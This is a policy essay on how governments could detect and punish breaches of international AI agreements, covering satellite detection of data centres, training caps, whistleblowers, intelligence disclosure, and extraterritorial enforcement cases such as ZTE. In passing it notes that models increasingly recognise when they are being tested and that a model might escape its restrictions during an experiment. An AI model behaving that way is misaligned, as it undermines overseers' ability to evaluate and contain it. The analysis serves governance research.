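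An intelligence agency should do better than this, since it can direct its own satellites, intercept messages and recruit people. But public researchers studying American sites can use the building and pollution permits that local governments put online, which no agency would have for sites in a hostile state. China is a better guide to what an agency would face, and researchers have still estimated the size of at least one important site there, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, the cooling equipment and company disclosures.

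Satellite images are also useful for exposing false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. A treaty that froze construction would be comparatively easy to check, as long as someone already knew where to look.

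Researchers disagree about how well satellites can find data centres when nobody knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large ones this way, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this figure mainly on a 2025 test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest one missed drew 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to fail.

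The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Clymer's result shows that software can recognise a data centre in a picture. However, the share of data centres it recognised does not measure how many hospitals and factories it would also flag in a search of a whole country, and each false alarm would take up an analyst's time. Ten megawatts is therefore best read as the size at which a building starts to look unusual from above, and an intelligence service would usually still need a tip to find it quickly.

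The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's reasons for expecting detection to get harder below that size. The counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and cover all kinds of data centres.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
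| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records also become less useful as computing sites get smaller. A power company would notice a steady 10 MW load, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power steadily. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100s. The records belong to the power company, so a foreign government would need the company's help or a source inside it.

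Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but outsiders don't know how much smaller.

### The enforcement breaking point

An agreement that limits computing power needs a threshold above which governments must keep watch. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a particular enforcement method stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Based on their evidence, the breaking point for satellite searches is around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

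The threshold is likely to fall over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so an agreement to prevent a dangerous capability must cover smaller and smaller sites. Better chips also fit the same computing power into a smaller building. The sites governments must find become harder to spot and more numerous, until searching for them is no longer practical.

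Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites would fail well before the other parts of enforcement. Inspectors can monitor a registered chip whether it sits beside ten others or ten thousand. Governments can track new chips from the factory, and a secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible for now. But unregistered chips are harder to find at smaller sites, because every sign that might reveal them is weaker. The eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare nevertheless cover monitoring known chips more fully than finding unknown ones.

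This is a good argument for starting to track chips early. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before tracking began. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the untracked chips would soon provide only a small share of total computing power. But they would still work, and each would become more useful to a violator as computing requirements fell.

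Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge two important gaps in their argument. They leave out consumer graphics cards, which may also be able to train AI models. They also assume that tracking works, without asking how the United States and China would each check that the other was tracking its own chips honestly. The second gap could defeat an agreement long before the threshold became too low for satellites to monitor.

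### Training runs

A limit on training normally caps the total number of calculations used to build a model. The time a site needs to reach the cap is

T = L / (N × s × u)

where L is the cap, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 calculations a second at the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI uses for its comparisons. If it achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s would pass a cap of 10^25 calculations in about two weeks, and 1,000 would take about five months. A cap of 10^27 would take 10,000 H100s about four years.

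The level of the cap therefore determines how useful satellites are. Among the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the four that specify a cap would ban training above a level between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Breaking the highest cap within a few months would take a site of 100,000 H100s or more, which is hard to hide from satellites. A site too small for satellites to find reliably could break the lower caps in the same time. One of the drafts would also require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, which is hundreds of times smaller than anything satellites can identify.

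Finding the site shows only that its owner could have broken the rule. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images cannot show what goes on inside a data centre, and that parked cars reveal little except that staff are present. Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was in use, partly because coloured streaks in the image showed that cooling fans were turning. But fans turn the same way whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. American analysts worked out what Syria's al-Kibar reactor was for by ruling out innocent explanations, which would not work for a large AI data centre because it always has one.

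Intercepted communications are of limited help because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that whatever leaves the site gives at best a weak signal. An agreement could fill this gap by letting inspectors install cameras, take measurements on the chips or rerun a sample of the declared work, but the host state would have to consent. Without that consent, an intelligence service has to rely on human sources and documents. Financial records may show that a developer has rented far more computing power than its declared work requires. However, rental contracts are often secret, and when Epoch AI began estimating which developers use the world's chips, it had to do so separately from its work on who owns them.

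The finished model can also be evidence of a breach if it is much more capable than the developer's permitted training should have made it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists testing for unexplained improvements as one way to check compliance, but warns that such a result can only justify a closer look. Researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a model will be after a given amount of training, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The method also doesn't work if a developer keeps its model secret.

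### Research

Some proposals would restrict research as well as chips, since better algorithms can deliver the same progress with less hardware. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who helped write one of the draft agreements, examined how governments might verify such restrictions, but he leaves open which research they should ban.

The main difficulty Scher identifies is that some of this research needs very little equipment. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the new techniques used in two leading language models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power, which is roughly one server. That is more than a thousand times below the limit for satellites, and Scher knows of no other method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Searching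 for hardware is therefore not a reliable way to detect such research.

The finding is less discouraging than it seems, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Scher cites research suggesting that some of the most important improvements behave differently at different scales, so a team trying to advance the most capable models would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. If it tested its ideas at a large monitored site, inspectors could compare its methods with those already known. Barnett's result also means that about half of the techniques needed more than eight H100s, although some of those may still have required far too few chips for a satellite search to find.

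Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations and ordinary intelligence work. Twelve cover organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and software that reviews their code. Five would check what registered chips are doing, and the last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Interviews could begin almost immediately, while most of the chip checks still need a lot of technical work.

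Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for detecting secret projects. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people can improve the most advanced AI, so an intelligence service would know roughly whom to watch. Researchers also write down their ideas and results, which investigators could find. Some might publish out of conviction or for recognition, and the IAEA already reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Scher also guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative, and it would not apply to a project that a government ordered.

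Watching people works only while people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of it within several years. A project that once needed hundreds of specialists might then need only a handful of staff and enough chips, which would leave few people for an intelligence service to recruit. Investigators would have to go back to looking for hardware, and small sites are already too hard to find. In this respect, a ban on research would be easier to enforce if it took effect soon.

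### Testing, safeguards and incident reports

Overhead images can help enforce a duty of conduct when it concerns outdoor objects. Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the 15 that a new permit allowed.

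For most AI safety duties, the evidence of a breach consists of test results, internal messages, incident logs and the memories of staff, rather than a physical object. A data centre looks the same, draws the same power and holds the same chips whether or not its owner tested a model for dangerous abilities before release.

Outsiders can see some of the consequences of a breach. Anyone with access to a released model can try to get past its safeguards, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may trace it to a particular product. But weak safeguards do not prove that the developer skipped the tests it had promised, since it may have run them badly or misread the results. Failure to report an incident is even harder to prove, because an investigator has to show both that the incident happened and that the company knew about it. An accident inside the company, such as a model escaping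 its restrictions during an experiment, may have no outside witnesses.

Employees are therefore the most likely source. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to expose secret research, and the case for them is at least as strong here, since usually several people inside a company, but few outside it, witness a breach of a testing or reporting duty. He recommends secure and anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and financial rewards. His model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

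Copying that programme for AI would be difficult because its rewards are paid out of penalties. International AI standards so far don't include fines, so a national regulator would have to impose them or a government would have to pay informants from its own budget. Scher's other suggestion, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, is better suited to countries where the government is hiding the breach. The CIA did something similar for Chang Hsien-yi when it moved him out of Taiwan.

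Whistleblowers have limits too. Staff may not know what their employer has promised, or may see only a small part of the work. Some will be mistaken, and a few will have a grudge or hope for a reward. A report is much more useful when it comes with documents, or when someone with legal powers can check it.

In most cases only the developer's home regulator can demand records, question staff under threat of prosecution and compare what a company reported with what its logs contain. It can also keep inspectors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests a cheaper measure in which several employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is complying. He concedes that a determined violator would lie, but the signatures would still help a prosecutor, since it is usually easier to prove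 that someone signed a false statement than that a company was careless.

Foreign governments have weaker options. They could intercept a company's messages or recruit one of its employees, but the leading developers are mostly American, and few US allies would risk being caught spying on them over an unreported incident. The United States can examine those companies without spying if it wants to. An ally that doubted an American developer's test results would have to ask Washington to investigate or wait for someone at the company to talk.

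## Turning secret intelligence into evidence others will accept

A government that has found a breach still has to convince other states that it happened. The government's best evidence is often secret, and if it reveals that evidence, the violator may learn how it was collected. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this the disclosure dilemma.

### What an accuser gains and loses

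Revealing the evidence can rally other governments against the violator, pressure the violator to stop and deter others from doing the same. But the violator can also learn from the evidence how it was caught. It may then change its telephones, move equipment out of a satellite's view or arrest the agent who talked, and the accuser loses a source it may need to catch the next breach.

President John F. Kennedy accepted that loss in 1962, when he published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The pictures won him support at home and showed that Moscow had broken its word. But the following March, a CIA memorandum warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid".

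A state loses much less by disclosing intelligence when the violator already knows about the source or cannot do anything about it. The United States, Britain and France publicly revealed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in 2009 after Iran had realised that they knew about it, so staying silent would have protected little.

If an accuser removes the sensitive details and publishes only its conclusions, inspectors have little to work with, and other governments may suspect manipulation because the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. Showing the full evidence only to close allies often reaches too few governments. On the IAEA's Board, in Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

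A government can sometimes use secret intelligence to find other evidence that it can show openly, as Britain and the United States did with the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*. It could likewise use commercial satellite images to point to an illegal AI data centre without explaining how it had found the site. It may have no comparable evidence to show for a forbidden training run or a skipped safety test.

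### A body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson's solution is for a member state to give raw intelligence in confidence to an international organisation, perhaps in a briefing to a few senior officials. The organisation's experts compare it with other information and, if they have the power, send inspectors. The organisation then publishes its conclusions without the details that would expose the source. The accusing state keeps most of its secrets, and other states get a judgement from a body with less reason to mislead them.

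For this to work, the organisation must have a reputation for judging evidence fairly and must store secrets safely, though its security need not be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, which still kept out nearly everyone else. States could instead let the organisation run its own intelligence operations, but few would agree because it might spy on them too.

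The IAEA has moved towards the bank-vault model since 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led it to use more intelligence from member states. In February 1993 American officials showed its Board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the effects of protecting secrets better. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that stronger protection led members to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

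The first finding is easier to believe than the second. Governments have an obvious reason to share more with an agency that keeps secrets better, although any count of confidential briefings is bound to be incomplete. The number of suspected facilities could have fallen for other reasons, because the IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s and the end of the Cold War made it easier to organise pressure on violators.

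Even if an international organisation can keep intelligence secure, states choose what to share with it. They have good reason to report a rival's breaches and keep quiet about a friend's. Secrecy also makes the organisation harder for outsiders to check. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, complained that the agency had never been very transparent and had become less so, according to the National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*.

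### Why an enforcer may hide a violation

A government may also stay silent about a violation because it fears how other states would react. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations can damage an agreement. States that learn that cheating is common will expect less disgrace if they cheat themselves, and those that learn a rival is building a weapon may want one too.

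Their model has three states: A, B and an enforcer. A may break the rule. The enforcer sees what A does, but B, which may feel threatened by A, does not. The enforcer can publish the breach and threaten punishment, or hide it at a small loss to itself. B then decides whether to break the rule as well.

Let Ω be the value that B places on its own compliance, b its benefit from having the weapon, and d the extra security that the weapon gives B if A has one too. B will copy a violation by A, but will not violate first, when

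b < Ω < b + d

B will build the weapon whatever A does if Ω is below b, and will never build it if Ω is above b + d. In either case, the enforcer may as well publish. When Ω is between b and b + d, publishing is safe only if the threat of punishment makes A give up its programme. The enforcer therefore hides a breach when A will not give up its programme and the news would lead B to build the weapon too.

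Hiding the breach works only while B remains unsure about it, as Carnegie and Carson show in an appendix. If B thinks that the probability of a hidden breach is k, it will keep to the rule as long as

k < (Ω − b) / d

If Ω is 5, b is 3 and d is 8, B would tolerate up to a 25% chance that A was secretly cheating. Each concealed breach that later comes to light gives B reason to raise its estimate of that chance, so an enforcer that keeps hiding breaches gradually becomes unable to reassure anyone. Carnegie and Carson suggest that this may partly explain why the IAEA gained more power after 1990.

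Carnegie and Carson's model includes only the fear of a rival. To keep it simple, they assume that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so their claim about disgrace rests on the historical cases.

The main case is Israel. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make it give the weapon up. The NPT had opened for signature only the year before. Kissinger wrote that public knowledge of the weapon was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that it would lead Egypt and Syria to seek Soviet nuclear protection, that the two might later build their own bombs, and that countries such as India, Japan and Sweden would feel freer to build them too.

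That September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding. Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and Nixon probably promised to stop pressing it to disarm and join the treaty. The New York Times reported on the arsenal in 1970. American officials had expected leaks, but hoped that enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' programmes by five to ten years.

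Carnegie and Carson examined 13 secret nuclear programmes. They conclude that the United States hid what it knew about five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case it thought that the programme was hard to reverse and that other states would react. It shared its information about the other eight, sometimes discreetly. When it discovered South Korea's programme in 1975, it alerted possible suppliers, leaked the story to reporters and threatened to cut military aid. South Korea suspended the programme the following year.

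All 13 cases fit the theory, but some support it only weakly. Carnegie and Carson admit that other motives could explain American silence about Pakistan, and in *Secrets in Global Governance* they use that silence as an example of a government protecting its sources. Iraq is also a weak case, because American agencies did not know about its main enrichment effort until 1991 and so could not have been hiding it.

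The same temptation could arise with AI. If a government exposed a rival's secret training run but could not stop it, its own companies and allies might conclude that there was no point in respecting the limit.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients for poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the State Department, recalled in an oral history that officials considered the information "solid gold" (excerpted in van Heijst, 2018, *Spy vs. Spy*). The CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if anyone asked about it.

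American diplomats first tried quietly to persuade China to call the *Yinhe* back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. In early August, China publicly denied the charge and accused the United States of bullying. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, while several Gulf ports hesitated to let it dock. Tkacik said Singapore's customs officers had found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open it because the hold was tightly packed.

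Saudi Arabia eventually offered to act as a neutral third party. At the port of Dammam, Saudi and Chinese officials searched about 600 containers with American experts present. The Americans went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. On 4 September the State Department admitted that the search had found no sign of the chemicals.

China demanded an apology and $13 million. The United States had recently imposed trade sanctions on China for allegedly sending missile parts to Pakistan, and China used the mistake to cast doubt on that claim too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Tkacik said Chinese officials cited the *Yinhe* from then on as a reason to ignore American intelligence. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the affair would make American officials too cautious about acting on the next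 report.

It remains unclear what went wrong. Some American officials insisted the chemicals had been aboard and that someone had unloaded or dumped them. Hua Di, a Chinese specialist quoted by the Stanford University News Service, said the Chinese had removed them and assumed an American agent would tell Washington. Tkacik could not rule out a deliberate trap. Even if the first report was correct, it was out of date by the time the search began.

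The neutral search settled whether the chemicals were aboard, but it came after weeks of public accusations. Ten years later, the United States and Britain confronted Libya only once they had the cargo from the *BBC China*, so an error would have done them far less harm.

### Iraq's inspectors and the case for war

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee Iraq's disarmament. UNSCOM depended on governments for intelligence and many of its staff. From 1996, its inspectors also intercepted Iraqi communications, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence, to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons work.

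In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera network and used it to listen to Iraq's military without telling the commission's leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports supported that accusation. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

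The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than for their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from states but refused to give them any in return. An inspectorate that takes information from intelligence agencies needs such a rule because its access to the sites it inspects is valuable to them.

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was still hiding banned weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, recounts in *The Age of Deception* (2011) that Powell played recordings of intercepted calls and showed satellite photographs. The United States revealed an unusual amount of secret material, but the Council could not question the people who had supplied it. Powell's description of mobile germ-weapons laboratories came largely from an Iraqi informant in Germany,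 whom the CIA had not interviewed and who later admitted lying.

The inspectors in Iraq checked some of the claims. Blix told the Council on 14 February that activity in one set of Powell's photographs could have been routine. In March ElBaradei reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fake. The United States and Britain invaded anyway that month, without the Council's approval, and searchers later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

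The war split both the Council and NATO, as Chesterman (2006) notes in *Reforming the United Nations*. American spying on the diplomats Powell was trying to persuade made matters worse. Chesterman (2006) describes a leaked email in which the US National Security Agency planned to intercept the calls and emails of all the other Council delegations except Britain's.

The damage lasted but was not permanent. When American officials publicised intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine in early 2022, sceptics brought up Iraq, but the invasion proved the warnings right. The Strategist's *Presenting intelligence* reports that the United States has since developed a formal procedure for such releases, called "strategic downgrades", which it apparently reserves for select situations. Dylan and Maguire, who study the public use of intelligence, welcome the practice but warn of its risks.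 A warning of invasion is also easier to prove right than an accusation of secret weapons work, because everyone can see whether the invasion happens.

### Why inspectors still need intelligence

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that an international inspectorate cannot do its job without intelligence agencies, although after UNSCOM it might reasonably want to avoid them. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret work, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit sites and confirm or disprove a suspicion. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both, but thinks governments should make it more common and less controversial.

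Iran shows why intelligence agencies and inspectors need each other. Several governments had been briefing the IAEA about possible undeclared nuclear work there since the early 1990s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank. The United States reportedly briefed it again in 2002, almost three months before an opposition group publicly accused Iran. But the inspectors could not verify any of this until Iran let them into the suspected sites.

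An inspectorate can protect itself by seeking information from several governments, testing it against its own evidence and visiting the site before it accuses anyone. Carnegie and Carson add that a record of rejecting faulty claims helps show that it does not simply believe what states tell it. The IAEA's November 2011 report on suspected Iranian weapons work drew on information from more than ten states as well as the agency's own.

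Russia still objected. Its diplomats had begun calling the agency's methods "intelligence-driven", the Carnegie Endowment reports, and Russia feared that bad information could give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had allies. Getting intelligence from several governments also protects against errors less than it seems to if those governments share intelligence with one another. The false story about Iraq's mobile laboratories reached Washington through Germany, so the two governments' agreement was not independent confirmation.

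A site visit is the strongest of these checks, but inspectors have to arrive before the evidence is hidden. The United States did not tell the IAEA about Syria's al-Kibar reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed it, and by then Syria had buried the remains. Inspectors found traces of uranium there, but the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor.

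### Who could receive secret evidence about AI?

No international AI body appears able to receive secret evidence today. The UN's scientific panel does not investigate breaches, and a secret given to the conference that oversees the Council of Europe's AI convention would reach every government taking part. National AI safety institutes compare testing methods through an international network, but the network has no authority to judge whether anyone has broken a rule.

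Britain's AI Security Institute is probably better placed than any of these, because it has technical experts and belongs to a government that already shares intelligence with the United States. But it is a national body, so China would have little reason to accept its conclusions. For now, an American official with secret evidence against a foreign developer would have to give it to allied governments, take it to the developer's own government, or publish it.

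A new body would have to protect companies' secrets as well as intelligence services'. Proof that a developer broke a rule might include its training methods or unreleased test results, which competitors would want to see. Trade disputes raise the same problem. South Korea once refused to hand over its shipbuilders' cost data in a dispute with the European Union, saying disclosure would hurt them, and the EU could not tell whether this was true or an excuse. Carnegie and Carson report that the World Trade Organization later improved its protection of such data, and that governments then shared more of it.

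The body would also need a right to inspect, or at least to question developers and examine their records. Otherwise it could only compare what governments chose to tell it. States may be slow to grant such powers. Carnegie and Carson find that governments and officials usually prefer existing arrangements until a shock forces a change. The IAEA had been inspecting nuclear sites for decades before the discovery of Iraq's programme provided that shock.

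## Prosecuting and penalising violators abroad

A government that has proved a breach still has to stop or punish the violator. It can use its own courts and regulators against a company or person if its law covers what they did abroad. Prosecutors can charge only offences that exist in national law, so a country would have to write an international AI standard into its own law before it could prosecute a developer for breaking it.

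### How a state's law reaches beyond its borders

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's application of its own law to conduct outside its territory. A state can claim this jurisdiction more easily than it can enforce it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. For example, American prosecutors can charge someone in Brazil under US law, but they cannot send police there to make the arrest without Brazil's consent.

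A state needs some link to the conduct to claim jurisdiction over it. The most widely accepted links are territory, when part of the offence took place inside the country, and nationality, when one of its citizens or companies committed it. Some states also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct because of its effects at home, for example when companies abroad fix the price of goods sold in the state's own market. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) notes that this "effects" doctrine is still disputed, especially outside competition law.

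The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which bans bribing foreign officials to win business, shows how far the accepted links can stretch. It covers American companies and citizens, and foreign companies with shares on a US exchange. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act Policy Paper* (2021), Congress extended it in 1998 to anyone, of any nationality, who acts on US territory to further a bribe. Prosecutors interpret that broadly, and *Global Firms and Global Sheriffs* (Crippa, 2023) reports that a payment in dollars or an email through an American provider can be enough.

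US prosecutors relied on similar links to charge officials of FIFA, world football's governing body, under other criminal laws. FIFA is based in Switzerland, most of the defendants came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and they made their deals mainly outside the United States. But some of the money had passed through US banks, and some of the people involved had carried bribe cheques through New York airports. Krisch found no sign that Switzerland or the defendants' home countries protested, and several governments extradited suspects.

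The United States can penalise an unusually wide range of conduct abroad because so much trade is in dollars, and most dollar payments pass through American banks. In May 2026 the Indian company Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million over purchases of gas that the US Treasury believed came from Iran. The seller was in Dubai, and the link to the United States was that US banks had processed 32 payments worth $192 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's quarterly survey.

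Any state can make such claims, but Krisch argues that only a few large economies can make much use of them. The European Union relies on its control over access to its market and ports. A ship that fished illegally on the high seas, for instance, can face punishment when it calls at an EU port.

Companies seldom challenge the broadest claims of US jurisdiction in court. Ross (2012) describes a Japanese company accused of helping to bribe officials over a gas project at Bonny Island, Nigeria. The company first refused to cooperate because it thought the United States had no jurisdiction, but later settled. The US Justice Department collected more than $1.5 billion from the companies in that scheme. Some American claims of jurisdiction may therefore persist mainly because fighting them is riskier than paying.

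### Controls that follow a product

US export controls can apply to a sale that involves no American person, bank or territory. If a German company buys a controlled American machine, for example, it may need a US licence to re-export it to a third country. A foreign product with American parts can also need a licence, generally if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

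The foreign direct product rule goes further, since it can cover goods with no American parts. It requires a US licence to sell a product that meets two conditions, even if the product never enters the United States. First, the product must be made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made using such technology. Second, its destination, recipient or intended use must be one the rule covers.

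The rule dates from 1959 but became much more important in 2020. The United States had already restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, but Huawei kept buying chips from TSMC in Taiwan because they contained too little American content to need a licence. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. It had good reason to obey because its factories depended on American machines and software, which the department could also have cut off. In October 2022 the department applied the same approach to advanced AI chips, which is partly why US prosecutors can pursue smugglers of chips made in Taiwan.

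### From investigation to settlement

Investigations often begin with a news report, a whistleblower or a company's own confession. Investigators avoid relying on secret intelligence in court because the defence may demand to know its source. Courts are also stricter about evidence than diplomats are. In April 2026 a Texas judge acquitted Ramón Rovirosa, a businessman whom a jury had convicted of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. Prosecutors had relied on English translations of Spanish messages without calling the translators as witnesses. The prosecutors have appealed.

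Prosecutors normally seek bank records or testimony from another country through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence. The other government can refuse or take years. According to *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017), bribery cases used to stall at this stage until a 1997 treaty obliged the main exporting countries to help one another.

An indictment, or formal criminal charge, can be useful even when the defendant is out of reach, because it puts them at risk of arrest when they travel. The US Justice Department announced bribery charges in 2013 against Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that Panamanian border police and Interpol found him in May 2026 and that he pleaded guilty in October.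 But he had stayed out of court for 13 years, and enforcement that slow would come far too late to stop a dangerous AI project.

Extradition, the formal handover of a suspect, usually requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries. Many states, including China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens. Even friendly governments can be slow. US prosecutors charged the Austrian banker Peter Weinzierl with laundering bribe money in September 2020, but Britain did not extradite him until May 2025. A request can also cause a diplomatic crisis, as one did for Canada after it arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, for the United States in 2018.

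Prosecutors can sometimes seize property without catching its owner. In 2018 Indonesia detained the *Wise Honest*, a North Korean ship carrying coal that UN Security Council sanctions barred North Korea from exporting. The United States took the ship the following year and asked a court for permanent ownership under US law, partly because more than $750,000 in payments linked to the shipment had gone through an American bank.

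The US government can blacklist a company without arresting or trying anyone. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled American goods to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department often refuses to grant one. A denial order is harsher and bars a company from almost any dealings in goods covered by US export law. Officials can impose either measure on a company whose government would never extradite anyone, but both do little harm to a company that doesn't need American products.

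Most large corporate cases end in a settlement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. Some settlements put an outside monitor inside the company to check that it does. The German engineering company Siemens accepted a monitor in 2008, when it paid $800 million to American authorities and about the same amount to German ones. A monitor could be especially valuable for AI rules, since it would give a foreign government access to a developer's internal records. But the government that imposes such supervision can end it. The waste company Stericycle signed a three-year agreement in 2022, after paying bribes in Latin America, and in April 2025 the Justice Department ended it ahead of schedule.

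### ZTE

The United States used several of these tools against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment. In 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE had sold Iran's main telephone company a surveillance system containing American products. US investigators eventually found that ZTE had shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences and had made 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea. In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List and published internal company documents describing how to hide such sales behind other firms.

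ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended, and accepted a monitor for three years. The Commerce Department also imposed a suspended seven-year denial order, which it could activate if ZTE broke the agreement. ZTE had promised to discipline 39 employees. It dismissed four senior ones but paid the other 35 their full bonuses and told American officials that it had not.

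The department activated the order in April 2018. ZTE could no longer buy the American chips used in many of its phones, and within four weeks it had stopped its main operations. The American suppliers stopped selling, so no US court had to enforce anything in China.

President Trump intervened in May, writing that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business because too many Chinese jobs were at risk. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department for ten years. The department lifted the ban in July but kept a new denial order in reserve. The US Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

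The settlement was severe and gave American officials more supervision of a Chinese company than any treaty would have. However, Trump decided its timing and terms during trade talks with China, so other companies could reasonably conclude that penalties were negotiable if their government had something to offer.

### Stopping ships

Penalties usually come after goods have arrived. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush launched in May 2003, aims instead to intercept cargoes connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or missiles. It followed an embarrassing incident in December 2002, when the Spanish navy, at American request, boarded the *So San*, a ship from North Korea that was flying no flag, and found 15 Scud missiles under its cargo. Yemen said it had bought them. No law prohibited the sale, and the United States let the ship go.

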